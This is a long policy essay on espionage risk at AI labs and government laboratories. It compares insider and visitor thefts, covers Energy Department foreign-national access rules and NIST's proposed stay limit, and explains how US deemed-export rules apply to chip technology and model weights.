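Unlike Fuchs, a spy today might be hired under a false name. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that it expects more attempts by people "seeking employment under false identities". Someone hired this way is a threat from the first day, and a lab that trusts new staff more with each month that passes without incident would be giving a patient spy the access he wanted.

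A long stay also lets a thief steal repeatedly. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight zero-day exploits (techniques for attacking software through flaws that have no fix yet) from an American defence contractor, according to the US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) identifies Williams as a former L3Harris executive and says he pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade-secret theft.

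Two former Twitter employees did something similar with user records. A lawsuit described in Gizmodo's *Twitter Employees Got a Saudi Dissident Kidnapped, Lawsuit Says* accuses them of opening user data 30,892 times for Saudi Arabia, in return for about $300,000 and luxury gifts. By 2023 a court had sentenced one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, to three and a half years in prison. A visitor who saw one screen of that database would have learned very little, because the Saudi government wanted information about particular critics and needed someone who could look them up.

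### Thefts on short visits

The best-known examples of theft by visitors come from the Cold War. As US-Soviet relations improved in the 1970s, Soviet delegations toured American companies and laboratories. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology transfer at the White House, described these tours in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article for the CIA's journal. At a Boeing plant, one guest had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the floor.

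The trick worked because a laboratory in Moscow could analyse a metal fragment at leisure, without anyone having to explain it. An AI lab has few physical objects like that. The closest equivalents are probably a whiteboard or an open laptop, which a guest can photograph.

Weiss's main evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave French intelligence thousands of documents in the early 1980s. The documents revealed a large organisation that collected Western technology by sending delegations, recruiting people inside companies and buying equipment through intermediaries. A delegation could help that organisation even if its members stole nothing, for example by finding out which employees to approach later.

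Modern thefts by visitors are hard to find in court records, and the closest example also involved an insider. Weiqiang Zhang worked in Kansas as a rice breeder for Ventria Bioscience, which had engineered rice to produce proteins for medical use. In 2013 he hosted visitors from a Chinese crop research institute, and customs officers found Ventria's seeds in their luggage as they left the country. Zhang had kept hundreds of the seeds at home. In 2018 a federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison. The visitors were in the United States only briefly, but they didn't need to get into a laboratory because Zhang had already taken the seeds.

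The table lists separately how long each person had been inside and what access the act required. The entries for Alfozan and Li are based on allegations.

| Person | Time inside before the first known act | Could a guest on a one-day visit have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | Three years | No, it took a login |
| Alfozan | About 14 months | Planting the recorder, yes; choosing the room and collecting the device, probably not |
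| Li | Joined in 2024, copied files in July 2025 | No, it took a login |
| Fuchs | About six months at Los Alamos | No, he reported on work that he was part of |
| Visitor to Boeing | Hours at most | Yes |

Fuchs is the only person in the table whose theft clearly depended on long participation in the work. Ding and Li needed accounts that a company can give to a new recruit, and it is unclear how much their seniority helped.

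### What the court record leaves out

Cases like that of Fuchs are rare in court because prosecutors have to show that a defendant took something specific, which is much easier with a file than with know-how. If a researcher spends four years learning to rescue failing training runs and then joins a lab in another country, there is usually no crime to charge. Length of stay matters most for this kind of knowledge, which is almost absent from the case record.

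The known cases also overrepresent insiders. An employer who suspects an employee can check their logs, badge scans and signed confidentiality agreement, while a visitor may leave only a name in the guest book. The lab is therefore unlikely to learn of anything a visitor overheard.

A large part of the known espionage is hacking, which involves neither a job nor a visit. The *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported cases through early 2023. About 46 percent involved cyber espionage. The list excludes more than 1,200 lawsuits that companies have brought against Chinese entities over intellectual property theft. It doesn't classify cases by how long anyone had inside access. It also covers only China, so it doesn't measure spying for other countries or theft by people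 with no foreign connection.

Many insiders seem to steal for themselves. Ding wanted to run a company, and the evidence did not establish that he was acting for the Chinese government when he took the files. Ji Wang, a fibre laser expert, stole defence research from his employer in the hope of starting a business in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. The jury did convict him of economic espionage, so similar ambitions can lead to different verdicts depending on what prosecutors can prove about a foreign government. In Li's case the alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, which a rule aimed at foreigners would not restrict.

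A theft for private gain can still harm national security, because a file taken to start a company in China may end up with the Chinese state. But the motive affects which warning signs are useful. Checking for secret job talks and an undeclared company would have identified Ding earlier than checking for contacts with Chinese intelligence.

Charges are weaker evidence than convictions, and some fail. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again. Anyone who counts cases from indictments should check later how they ended.

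Even a complete list of thefts would not be enough to calculate the risk of employing someone, because that risk also depends on how many people never steal. Suppose, as an invented example, that the known thieves are nine employees and one visitor. If investigators catch one in three employees who steal but only one in 30 visitors who do, the true totals are 27 employees and 30 visitors. Suppose also that the labs had 5,000 employees who each worked 500 days, and 50,000 visitors who each came for one day.

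The risk per person is then 27 in 5,000 (0.54 percent) for employees and 30 in 50,000 (0.06 percent) for visitors, so an employee is nine times as risky as a visitor. But the employees worked 2.5 million days in total, so their risk per day is about 0.001 percent, and a day with a visitor is roughly 56 times as risky as a day with an employee. The risk per person is more useful for deciding whom to hire, and the risk per day for deciding how closely to watch someone today.

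The same calculation for foreign staff would require knowing how many foreign nationals have worked at the labs and how long each stayed. The labs publish neither figure, so outsiders can't tell whether Ding and Alfozan come from a group with an unusually high rate of theft or from a very large group in which theft is rare.

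## How government laboratories treat visits and long assignments

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons design, and logs foreign researchers' requests for access to them in a central database. AI labs do not publish such records. For years the department classed these researchers as visitors if they stayed for up to 30 days and as assignees if they stayed longer. Its current rules no longer use these categories, which were close to the distinction between limited exposure and embedded access.

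### The end of the 30-day line

According to the DOE Office of Science's *Foreign Visits and Assignments (FV&A)*, a *visit* in 2008 meant access for 30 calendar days or less, and an *assignment* meant access for more than 30 consecutive days but less than two years. Jefferson Lab's *Unclassified Foreign Visits & Assignment* treated a stay of exactly 30 days as an assignment. Under either definition, someone who came for three weeks every other month could still have counted as a visitor, even though repeated visits can pass on skill, as they did among the laser builders.

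The Department of Energy's current order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), known as Order 142.3C, dates from 31 March 2026. Foreign researchers have to make an *access request* whether they want to attend a technical meeting for an afternoon, work at the site for two years, or use the department's information or technology remotely without ever coming to the site.

The length of a stay still matters, but the thresholds are now in years. An approval can last up to two years without a break if the person comes from a listed country, the subject is sensitive, or the work is in one of the more restricted areas of a site, and up to four years otherwise. No approval can outlast the person's legal right to be in the United States. People can renew their approvals, so a researcher could spend a decade at a laboratory. The main effect of the limits is that the department has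 to review each person again.

The order exempts a few kinds of superficial contact, including public events, escorted deliveries, and lunch with a friend in an area open to the public. Senior officials at headquarters can also receive foreign government representatives for up to one day without the usual advance review. For most other guests, a short stay saves little paperwork. Berkeley Lab's *Site Access for Foreign National Visitors* gives a processing time of about 21 days for visitors from unlisted countries, even though the laboratory doesn't have to wait for the department's approval for them.

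### Who checks and who approves

The amount of checking depends mostly on a person's nationality and subject. The department keeps a list of sensitive countries, which includes *countries of risk*, such as China, and state sponsors of terrorism. It counts people as nationals of a country of risk if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for an organisation based there. A French citizen born in Shanghai therefore goes through the same checks as a Chinese citizen.

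The order exempts US citizens wherever they were born but covers green-card holders, which makes it stricter than the deemed-export rule. A national laboratory would still have classed Linwei Ding as a foreign national from a country of risk after he got his green card.

| Who is asking | Checks | Who gives final approval | Longest single approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| National of an unlisted country, ordinary subject and area | CV if the person will do research | The site, often the laboratory director | Four years |
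| National of another listed country | CV if the person will do research, and a search of government records | The site | Two years |
| National of a country of risk, unrestricted technology | Long questionnaire and a search of government records | The site | Two years |
| National of a country of risk, restricted technology | The same, plus vetting with intelligence agencies | An under secretary | Two years |
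| National of a state sponsor of terrorism, no green card | Long questionnaire and a search of government records | The Secretary of Energy, a deputy or an under secretary; the site can approve extensions | Two years |

The search of government records, which the department calls an *indices check*, shows whether other agencies hold information on the person. It is valid for two years, and the department recommends requesting it at least 45 days before access begins. The questionnaire covers ten years of work, all published papers and their co-authors, any money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, and any close relatives who work for such a government.

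"Restricted technology" means anything in the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging research that the department wants to protect but that classification and export controls do not yet cover. If a Chinese researcher applies to work on something in the matrix, the department's local office must first agree to pursue the request, and someone must then explain in writing how the access would benefit the United States.

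The order sets looser rules for *user facilities*, the shared instruments that outside scientists book time on. At many of them, researchers can skip the risk-matrix review. If they come from a listed country that is neither a country of risk nor a state sponsor of terrorism, they can also start before the search of government records is complete.

Every foreign national also has a *host*, an employee who is responsible for the guest's conduct and must know the work well enough to understand what the guest is doing. Hosts from a country of risk cannot take on guests from any listed country. People from listed countries cannot directly supervise a contractor's employee who holds a security clearance, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

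### Foreign nationals at defence contractors

Cleared defence contractors are private companies that the government has approved to handle classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements* allow them to host foreign nationals on long classified visits or assignments only when this is essential to a contract or government agreement, such as a joint venture. The contractor must give advance notice to the government agency that oversees its security. The contractor also needs a technology control plan for any foreign national who works at a cleared site or visits for a long period, unless the agency decides that existing procedures are adequate.

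A short classified visit has its own approval process. The visitor's government sends a request, usually through its embassy, and the US agency concerned decides what the host contractor may disclose. If the agency refuses, the contractor can still receive the visitor but can share only public information. The contractor can't use a visit approval to employ a foreign national who needs export-controlled information, because that requires an export authorisation. Foreign nationals can't have access to some secrets however long they stay. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations reserves classified American cryptographic information for US citizens.

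The contractor rules do not specify how many days make a foreign national's visit long-term. They define a one-time visit as normally 30 days or fewer, but that definition is for American employees travelling abroad.

Energy Department hosts must tell guests what restrictions apply to their access, whereas the contractor rules forbid contractors to tell foreign visitors what the government has authorised them to see or where the limits are. Guests need to know the limits to keep to them, but a dishonest guest could use them as a guide to what is valuable. A long-term colleague would probably work out the limits anyway from the meetings they are not invited to.

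### What the counts of Chinese nationals measure

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten colleagues asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all the laboratories. According to their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), about 3,200 Chinese nationals had been approved for access to sites, information or technologies in fiscal 2024. The figure excludes permanent residents, and it may include people who never came to a laboratory, because it covers access to information as well as sites.

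In a letter of 23 June 2026, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee gave separate figures for fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They reported about 1,900 short-term visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

The January letter refers to people, but the June letter doesn't make clear whether its figures for visits and assignments count people or approvals. If they count approvals, someone who visited twice and then began an assignment would be counted three times. The user-facility figure counts occasions. Adding all four numbers gives more than 10,000, which would be a badly wrong estimate of how many Chinese nationals had access.

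Visits and assignments in fiscal 2025 add up to 3,200, the same as the fiscal 2024 total. The 2024 figure may therefore include visits and assignments but not employees, though neither letter confirms this.

Older figures have the same problem. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports "nearly 30,000 trips" by citizens of China, Iran and Russia. It then gives evidently the same total as a number of people, including 28,028 Chinese nationals between September 2021 and August 2024. The Chinese figure would average over 9,000 a year, almost three times the 3,200 in the January letter. Repeat visits, green-card holders or both could explain the gap.

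Even an accurate count of approvals would be a poor measure of exposure. If the average visit lasted five days and the average assignee worked 200 days a year (both invented numbers), the 1,900 visits would come to 9,500 days on site and the 1,300 assignments to 260,000, about 27 times as many. Assignees and employees almost certainly account for most of the time that Chinese nationals spend in the laboratories.

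### The weapons-laboratory ban and the GATE Act

Since 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have been barred from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Congress included the ban in the defence authorisation act of December 2024. It also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion. The ban applies to any length of stay, from a one-hour meeting to a permanent job.

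The Energy Department calls this ban an "absolute prohibition", but the Secretary of Energy can waive it in individual cases after certifying to Congress that the visit is in the national interest. Permanent residents are exempt, according to Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. Order 142.3C does not mention that exemption in its account of the ban. Ambrose adds that Marco Rubio, then a senator, had proposed a similar ban for all the national laboratories, which Congress did not adopt.

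The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill for fiscal 2026 included further restrictions on nationals of the same four countries, with exceptions. The Energy Department's order three months later still applies the absolute ban only to the nuclear weapons and naval propulsion sites.

The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act would extend a ban to all 17 laboratories, add Cuba to the countries covered, and revoke existing approvals. The Energy Department could grant a waiver if it found that the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to report each one to Congress within 30 days. Cotton and Lee introduced the bill in March 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). Representative Pat Harrigan took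 up a House version in August. The Washington Free Beacon expected the bill to win broad bipartisan support, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' account of Democratic opposition in the Senate.

### Whether the checks work

The senators want a ban because they believe vetting is inadequate. In the January letter, they argue that there are more Chinese applicants than the department's counterintelligence office can handle, and that China hides its researchers' links to the Communist Party. They add that Beijing can force even an honest scientist to hand over what they have learned. They see AI as a new reason for urgency, because President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is meant to use the national laboratories to help the United States beat China in AI.

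The claim about volume should be the easiest to test, but the senators don't say how many cases the office can review or how large its backlog is. Their point about hidden links is stronger, since a search of government records finds only what some agency already knows. The point about coercion would apply even if the vetting were perfect, and its strength depends on how often Beijing pressures researchers abroad.

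The Biden administration had opposed an early version of the weapons-laboratory ban in June 2024, arguing that the sites already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024). The fact that the laboratories screen visitors does not show that the screening catches the right ones. A letter from the Office of Senator Joni Ernst (2025) quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warning about threats, but that is not evidence of how well the screening works either. To settle the question, an audit would have to show how many people the department turned away and how many of those it approved later stole something.

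Ding's case roughly shows what periodic checks would miss. If Google had approved him for two years at a time, starting when it hired him in May 2019, it would have reviewed him in May 2021, a year before he started copying files, and again in May 2023, when he had already taken most of them. Order 142.3C also requires foreign nationals to report changes of employment within 30 days. That might have exposed his plans in time if he had been honest about them.

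### A three-year limit at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, came close to limiting how long foreign researchers could stay in total. Researchers told Physics Today for *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* that a senior manager had confirmed a three-year limit at a meeting on 4 February 2026, and that it would count time already served. NIST depends heavily on guests, with about 4,100 visiting associates and 3,400 employees at its two main campuses. Several hundred of these people are not US citizens.

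The limit would have affected doctoral students most. A science PhD takes five to seven years, so the rule "basically bans all foreign national grad students", a NIST source said in Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026). The House Science Committee Democrats (2026) made the same objection in a letter of 19 February and complained that NIST had not kept its own scientists informed. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, NIST's public affairs office said only that the policy was meant to safeguard American science.

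On 6 March acting director Craig Burkhardt emailed staff that there was no "mandated time limit or cap" on how long an associate could stay. Boulder Reporting Lab described this as an apparent retreat. NIST had never published the limit, so it is unclear whether Burkhardt withdrew a policy or denied that there was one.

The Colorado Sun reported that a proposal to limit foreign workers at federal laboratories was disrupting Icarus Quantum, a Boulder company that grew out of NIST and still relies on the agency's laboratory space. NIST had just awarded the company $400,000.

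Immigration law can shorten a stay even where a laboratory sets no limit. A federal rule due to take effect on 15 September 2026 will give foreign students a fixed date by which they must leave or get an extension. More than 95 percent of non-citizen PhD students in physics and astronomy take over four years to finish, according to AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026). Because an Energy Department approval can't outlast a student's legal status, a delayed extension could also interrupt their research.

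A three-year limit is a poor defence against theft, since it would not have stopped Fuchs or, if the allegations are true, Alfozan. It would do more to keep people from building up tacit skill, which takes longer than theft, but the laboratory would lose that skill whenever it sent someone away.

### What an AI lab could copy

No comparable rule covers private AI labs in general, though a lab that became a cleared contractor would have to follow the contractor rules at its cleared sites. The expiry date would be the easiest part of the Energy Department's system for a lab to adopt. A lab could have every employee's permission to read model weights lapse unless a manager renewed it, whatever the employee's nationality. The interval would have to be much shorter than two years, because copying the weights takes little time.

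The rule about hosts would also suit an AI lab that receives technical visitors. A security guard can keep a guest out of the wrong room, but only a host who understands the research will notice when the guest's questions move from the published model to an unreleased one.

The government's background checks are harder to copy. A company can read a CV and call former employers, but it can't search intelligence files by itself. The department also doesn't require an access request for non-sensitive information that is already public or due for publication, which covers much of its unclassified science. An AI lab would need stricter rules for results it means to keep secret.

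A limit on total stay would not suit AI labs. Many of NIST's foreign researchers are guests who expect to leave eventually, while an AI lab hires people it wants to keep. If a lab dismissed its foreign engineers after three years, it would lose them at about the time they had become most useful to a competitor, and some might have to take that experience back to their home countries.

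## How the deemed-export rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Before an AI lab shows someone a file, it has to check whether the recipient is a foreign person, whether the contents are technology or source code, whether they are controlled for that person's country, and whether showing them would be a release. The lab needs a licence only if every answer is yes and no exception applies. These duties begin on a foreign employee's first day, so a cap on how long foreigners may stay would not relieve the lab of them.

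### From a file to an export

In the EAR, *technology* means information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair a product. A blueprint is technology, and so is an engineer's spoken explanation of it. The rule therefore doesn't cover some information a spy might want from a lab, such as a launch date or a list of customers.

The rule can apply to *source code*, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to *object code*, the compiled form that a machine runs. A foreign employee can therefore use a compiled program without receiving an export, but reading its source code might count as one. This exclusion is of little use to AI labs because engineers write much of their training code in Python and normally run it from readable files.

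Almost everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, but this does not by itself mean a licence is needed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*. Whether an item needs a licence depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed product, program or technology a code and one or more reasons for control. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

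A listed item may need a licence for one country and not for another. As of June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, required a licence to export one large group of items to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. If a technology belonged to that group and no other control applied, a lab could explain it to a British guest without a licence but would need one to explain it to a French guest.

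The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) covers two kinds of release: inspections that reveal technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples, so the rule covers brief contact.

However, an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals controlled information. A guest who walks past a closed server cabinet learns nothing about how to make the chips inside, but a diagram on the wall might reveal some of that information. Similarly, an engineer whose account can open a controlled folder has not received its contents until someone opens the folder or describes what is in it. Using a password or decryption key to cause a release needs the same permission as an export, even when the same person uses the password or key and reads the file.

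### Who counts as foreign, and from where

The rule exempts US citizens, green-card holders and what the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* calls "protected individuals", but not people on H-1B, student or tourist visas. For roughly Linwei Ding's first two years at Google, the company would therefore have had to consider the rule before showing him controlled technology. That requirement ended when he got his green card, even if his job and colleagues stayed the same.

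The exemption applies only to what people receive inside the country. A green-card holder who carries or emails a controlled file to Beijing is making an ordinary export and may need a licence.

For everyone else, the rule uses the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A man born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If he then became a permanent resident of Germany, he would count as German, even if he kept his Canadian passport. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* tells employers to ask the bureau when someone's status is uncertain, for example because of a link to a missile programme. The bureau then looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

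A French citizen born in Shanghai would face extra checks at a national laboratory because the Department of Energy also considers birthplace, but the EAR treats that person only as French. The EAR approach is easier for employers to apply, since a passport or residence card is usually all they need to check, but it leaves out most of what a counterintelligence officer would want to know about the person.

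### Published work and fundamental research

Published information, the content of published patent applications and what universities teach in catalogue courses are not subject to the EAR. Neither is information that arises from *fundamental research*, which means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

These exclusions come partly from the Cold War argument over Soviet visitors. Three years after the National Academies panel's reassuring report on open science, President Reagan made it policy, in National Security Decision Directive 189, to leave the products of unclassified fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The exclusions are also practical, since requiring a licence to show a Chinese colleague a paper would protect nothing if anyone in Beijing could download it.

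Much of the work inside an AI lab resembles academic research but falls outside the exclusion because the lab does not intend to publish the results. If a team publishes one paper and holds back another, it can freely discuss only the first. If the researchers used controlled chip technology to do the published work, that technology stays controlled both while they use it and after the paper appears.

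### No minimum time

The definitions of an export and a release do not depend on how long the foreign person has been in the building. A Chinese visitor who reads a controlled drawing for one minute may have received an export to China, but a Chinese engineer can work at the same company for ten years without receiving one if none of the work needs a licence.

According to the University of Nevada, Reno, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule applies to each release of information, so length of employment matters only because a longer stay provides more occasions for a release.

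Suppose one in every 10,000 of a lab's internal documents contains controlled technology and is misfiled. An engineer who opens 20 different documents a day gets through 10,000 in 500 working days, and has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one controlled document in that time. A guest who sees 20 documents picked from the same collection has about a 0.2 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why export-control officers worry more about staff than about tours. Moving the controlled files to a separate server is a cheap remedy that reduces the engineer's risk almost to zero, however long she works there.

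Where the regulations do take employment into account, they have tended to relax the rule for insiders. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on several advanced technologies, including parts of quantum computing and chip manufacturing. According to the June 2026 text in the eCFR, a company could generally go on sharing most of this technology, including future versions, with foreign employees and contractors who were working there on 6 September 2024, even those hired that day. If the company hired a Chinese quantum engineer a month later, it would have needed a licence to show them documents that Chinese colleagues hired before the cutoff could see without one.

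BIS probably meant to avoid halting work already under way, since people employed in early September were no more trustworthy than those employed in October. Still, the person with longer access did not need a licence.

### What in an AI lab is controlled

Chip technology is the most obvious candidate for deemed-export controls, at least at companies like Google that design their own chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the technology for making them. But the June 2026 text excluded deemed exports from these restrictions. Under them, a company would have needed a licence to send a technical file for an advanced AI chip to Shanghai, but not to show the file to a Chinese engineer in California.

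The exclusion did not cover technology for developing or producing *gate-all-around* chips, which use a newer kind of transistor whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. A company needed a licence before giving this technology to Chinese nationals. The grandfather clause did not exempt these engineers, though a separate general licence, which permits a whole class of transactions without individual applications, covered some cases. BIS amended other parts of the chip controls in November 2026, so a lab would have to check the current text before relying on either provision.

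The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, in its last days, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. Weights were listed as entry 4E091, where E denotes technology. According to the National Law Review, the entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including training after the initial stage.

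Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one were also exempt, even if their training had passed the 10^26 mark, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The set of controlled weights would therefore have shrunk whenever someone published a stronger open model. For the remaining controlled weights, BIS would presume approval for a group of allied countries and denial for everywhere else, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes.

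Deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country needed no licence. Another part of the EAR defines such an employee as someone employed for at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full-time under the company's direction. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at OpenAI would have needed no licence to receive the weights, but a Chinese professor visiting for a week would have needed one and probably would not have got it.

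This came close to distinguishing embedded access from limited exposure, with licences required for limited exposure. It is only weak evidence that BIS thought permanent staff were safer. Labs could hardly have trained models if much of their engineering staff had been waiting for licences, and BIS may have trusted the companies to protect their most valuable files from their own employees.

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 with a main compliance date of 15 May, according to the GAO. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had not specifically addressed what would happen to the weights entry, and the licence requirement was still in the regulations in June 2026.

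The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS also removed a companion rule that could extend the control to weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS can still require an individual company to obtain a licence by sending it a letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

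No entry on the control list seems to cover ordinary methods for training language models, even valuable ones that a lab keeps secret. An engineer can therefore usually explain an unpublished training method to a Chinese colleague without a licence. If the colleague later takes the method to another company, the lab may have a claim for theft of trade secrets, but it probably did not break export law by sharing the method with him.

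BIS could change this fairly quickly. It can put an unlisted item into a temporary category, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it. The listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it by two more if the government has proposed an international control, and a senior official can approve further extensions. A temporary listing for training methods would make the deemed-export rule far more important to AI labs, but it would be hard to write. BIS would have to describe secret methods precisely enough for companies to recognise them, in a document that rivals could read.

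### When the model writes the blueprint

Export lawyers normally classify documents that already exist. In a Just Security article on vetting foreign talent, Khawam and Schnabel argue that labs also have to consider documents their models could generate. In their view, some outputs of frontier models are controlled technology or, under the arms-export rules, controlled technical data.

The argument starts from the definition of technology, which depends on what the information can do, not on who or what produced it. A page that explains how to produce a controlled item is treated the same whether an engineer or a model wrote it. An unreleased model with few safeguards may be able to write such a page. If a foreign employee in California asks for it and reads the answer, controlled information has reached a foreign person, even if none of the lab's files contained it before. The two authors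 would judge each exchange separately, and do not claim that every output is controlled or that the model itself must be.

The risk of encountering controlled technology is greatest in safety testing, because someone checking whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack deliberately seeks the most dangerous answer it can give. An employee who uses the same model to tidy up code will almost never encounter such technology.

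One weakness in the argument is that models learn largely from public text. If an answer only repeats what is in a textbook, it is published information, so the EAR do not apply to it. But a capable model may combine scattered public facts into a working procedure that no one has published, or may have learned from private documents. Nobody can tell which has happened from the answer alone, so an export-control officer would have to search the literature to find out.

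Inaccurate answers are also hard to classify. A plausible but wrong recipe is not obviously "necessary" for producing anything, so it may not count as "technology" under the rule. Read literally, this means a lab might have to test the recipe to know whether it had broken the law. It would be sensible for a lab to treat a plausible answer as controlled until an expert has reviewed it, but this is a precaution rather than an interpretation of the regulation.

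It is also unclear who would be releasing the information. Ordinarily one person shows something to another, but here the employee asks a machine and reads the reply alone. The EAR text gives Khawam and Schnabel some support on this point, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". A foreign tester who prompts a model for controlled technology could fit that wording. Whether the lab is also responsible may depend on what it knew the test was likely to produce.

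The most serious objection is probably the practical one. A lab cannot apply for a licence to release something specific when it does not know what the model will write. Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs log prompts and answers so that they can at least find and report a release afterwards. This would work for a few dozen testers, but thousands of employees using internal models all day would generate more text than any compliance department could read.

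If the argument is right, a demonstration can be riskier than it looks, because a host who lets a guest type freely into an unreleased model no longer controls what the guest sees. That control was the main safeguard on a short visit.

### The stricter rules for weapons

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles and the *technical data* needed to make or use them. The ITAR definition of release, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, is nearly the same as the EAR's. It includes visual inspection and spoken or written exchanges, and it has no minimum time either.

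The ITAR is much stricter than the EAR about nationality. According to Boston College, a release under the ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The Iranian-born Canadian who counts as Canadian under the EAR therefore still counts as Iranian under the ITAR, and a naturalised French citizen who used to hold Chinese citizenship still counts as Chinese.

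Khawam and Schnabel note that the ITAR have a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. This makes uncertainty about model outputs a bigger problem, because a lab may not know in advance whether an answer will contain EAR technology or ITAR technical data. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, while letting them use the models for other work.

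### Three people and a few files

The table applies the EAR to a Chinese engineer with a permanent job and a work visa, a Chinese citizen with a green card, and a British citizen who visits for a day. It assumes that the British visitor has not acquired another nationality or residency since becoming British, that no one is on a government blacklist, and that no other control covers the file. The chip rows use the June 2026 text.

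| What they see | Chinese engineer | Green-card holder | British visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for an advanced AI chip | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Production file for a gate-all-around chip | Licence, unless a general licence applies | No licence | No licence |
| Weights of a closed frontier model, under the AI Diffusion Rule | No licence, as a permanent employee | No licence | Licence on paper, though an exception for allies probably applied |
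| The same weights since 19 November 2026 | No licence, unless BIS has sent the lab a letter | No licence | No licence, unless BIS has sent the lab a letter |
| Published research paper | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The word "sees" is imprecise for the weights, because only a copy of the file would be useful. A day visitor has no reason to receive a copy, so the entry for the British guest illustrates how the rule was written more than a problem a lab was likely to face.

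The engineer and the green-card holder may have the same birthplace, education, relatives and job, but only the engineer ever needs a licence. The rule also does not cover tacit skill, which either of them could take to a company in China without having received any controlled documents.

### Applying for a licence

According to Just Security, each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the person might pass the technology on. BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as the safeguards in a technology control plan. Exceptions in the EAR let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without applying, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A lab would have to file 40 applications to give 40 Chinese engineers access to the same controlled file.

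Under the EAR, BIS and the other agencies involved should decide a licence application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but some delays don't count towards that limit, such as time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant. Until the licence arrives, the employer has to keep the person away from the controlled work, so a new engineer may spend several months on another project. An application is hardly worth the trouble for an afternoon visit, and the host will usually leave controlled material out of the presentation instead.

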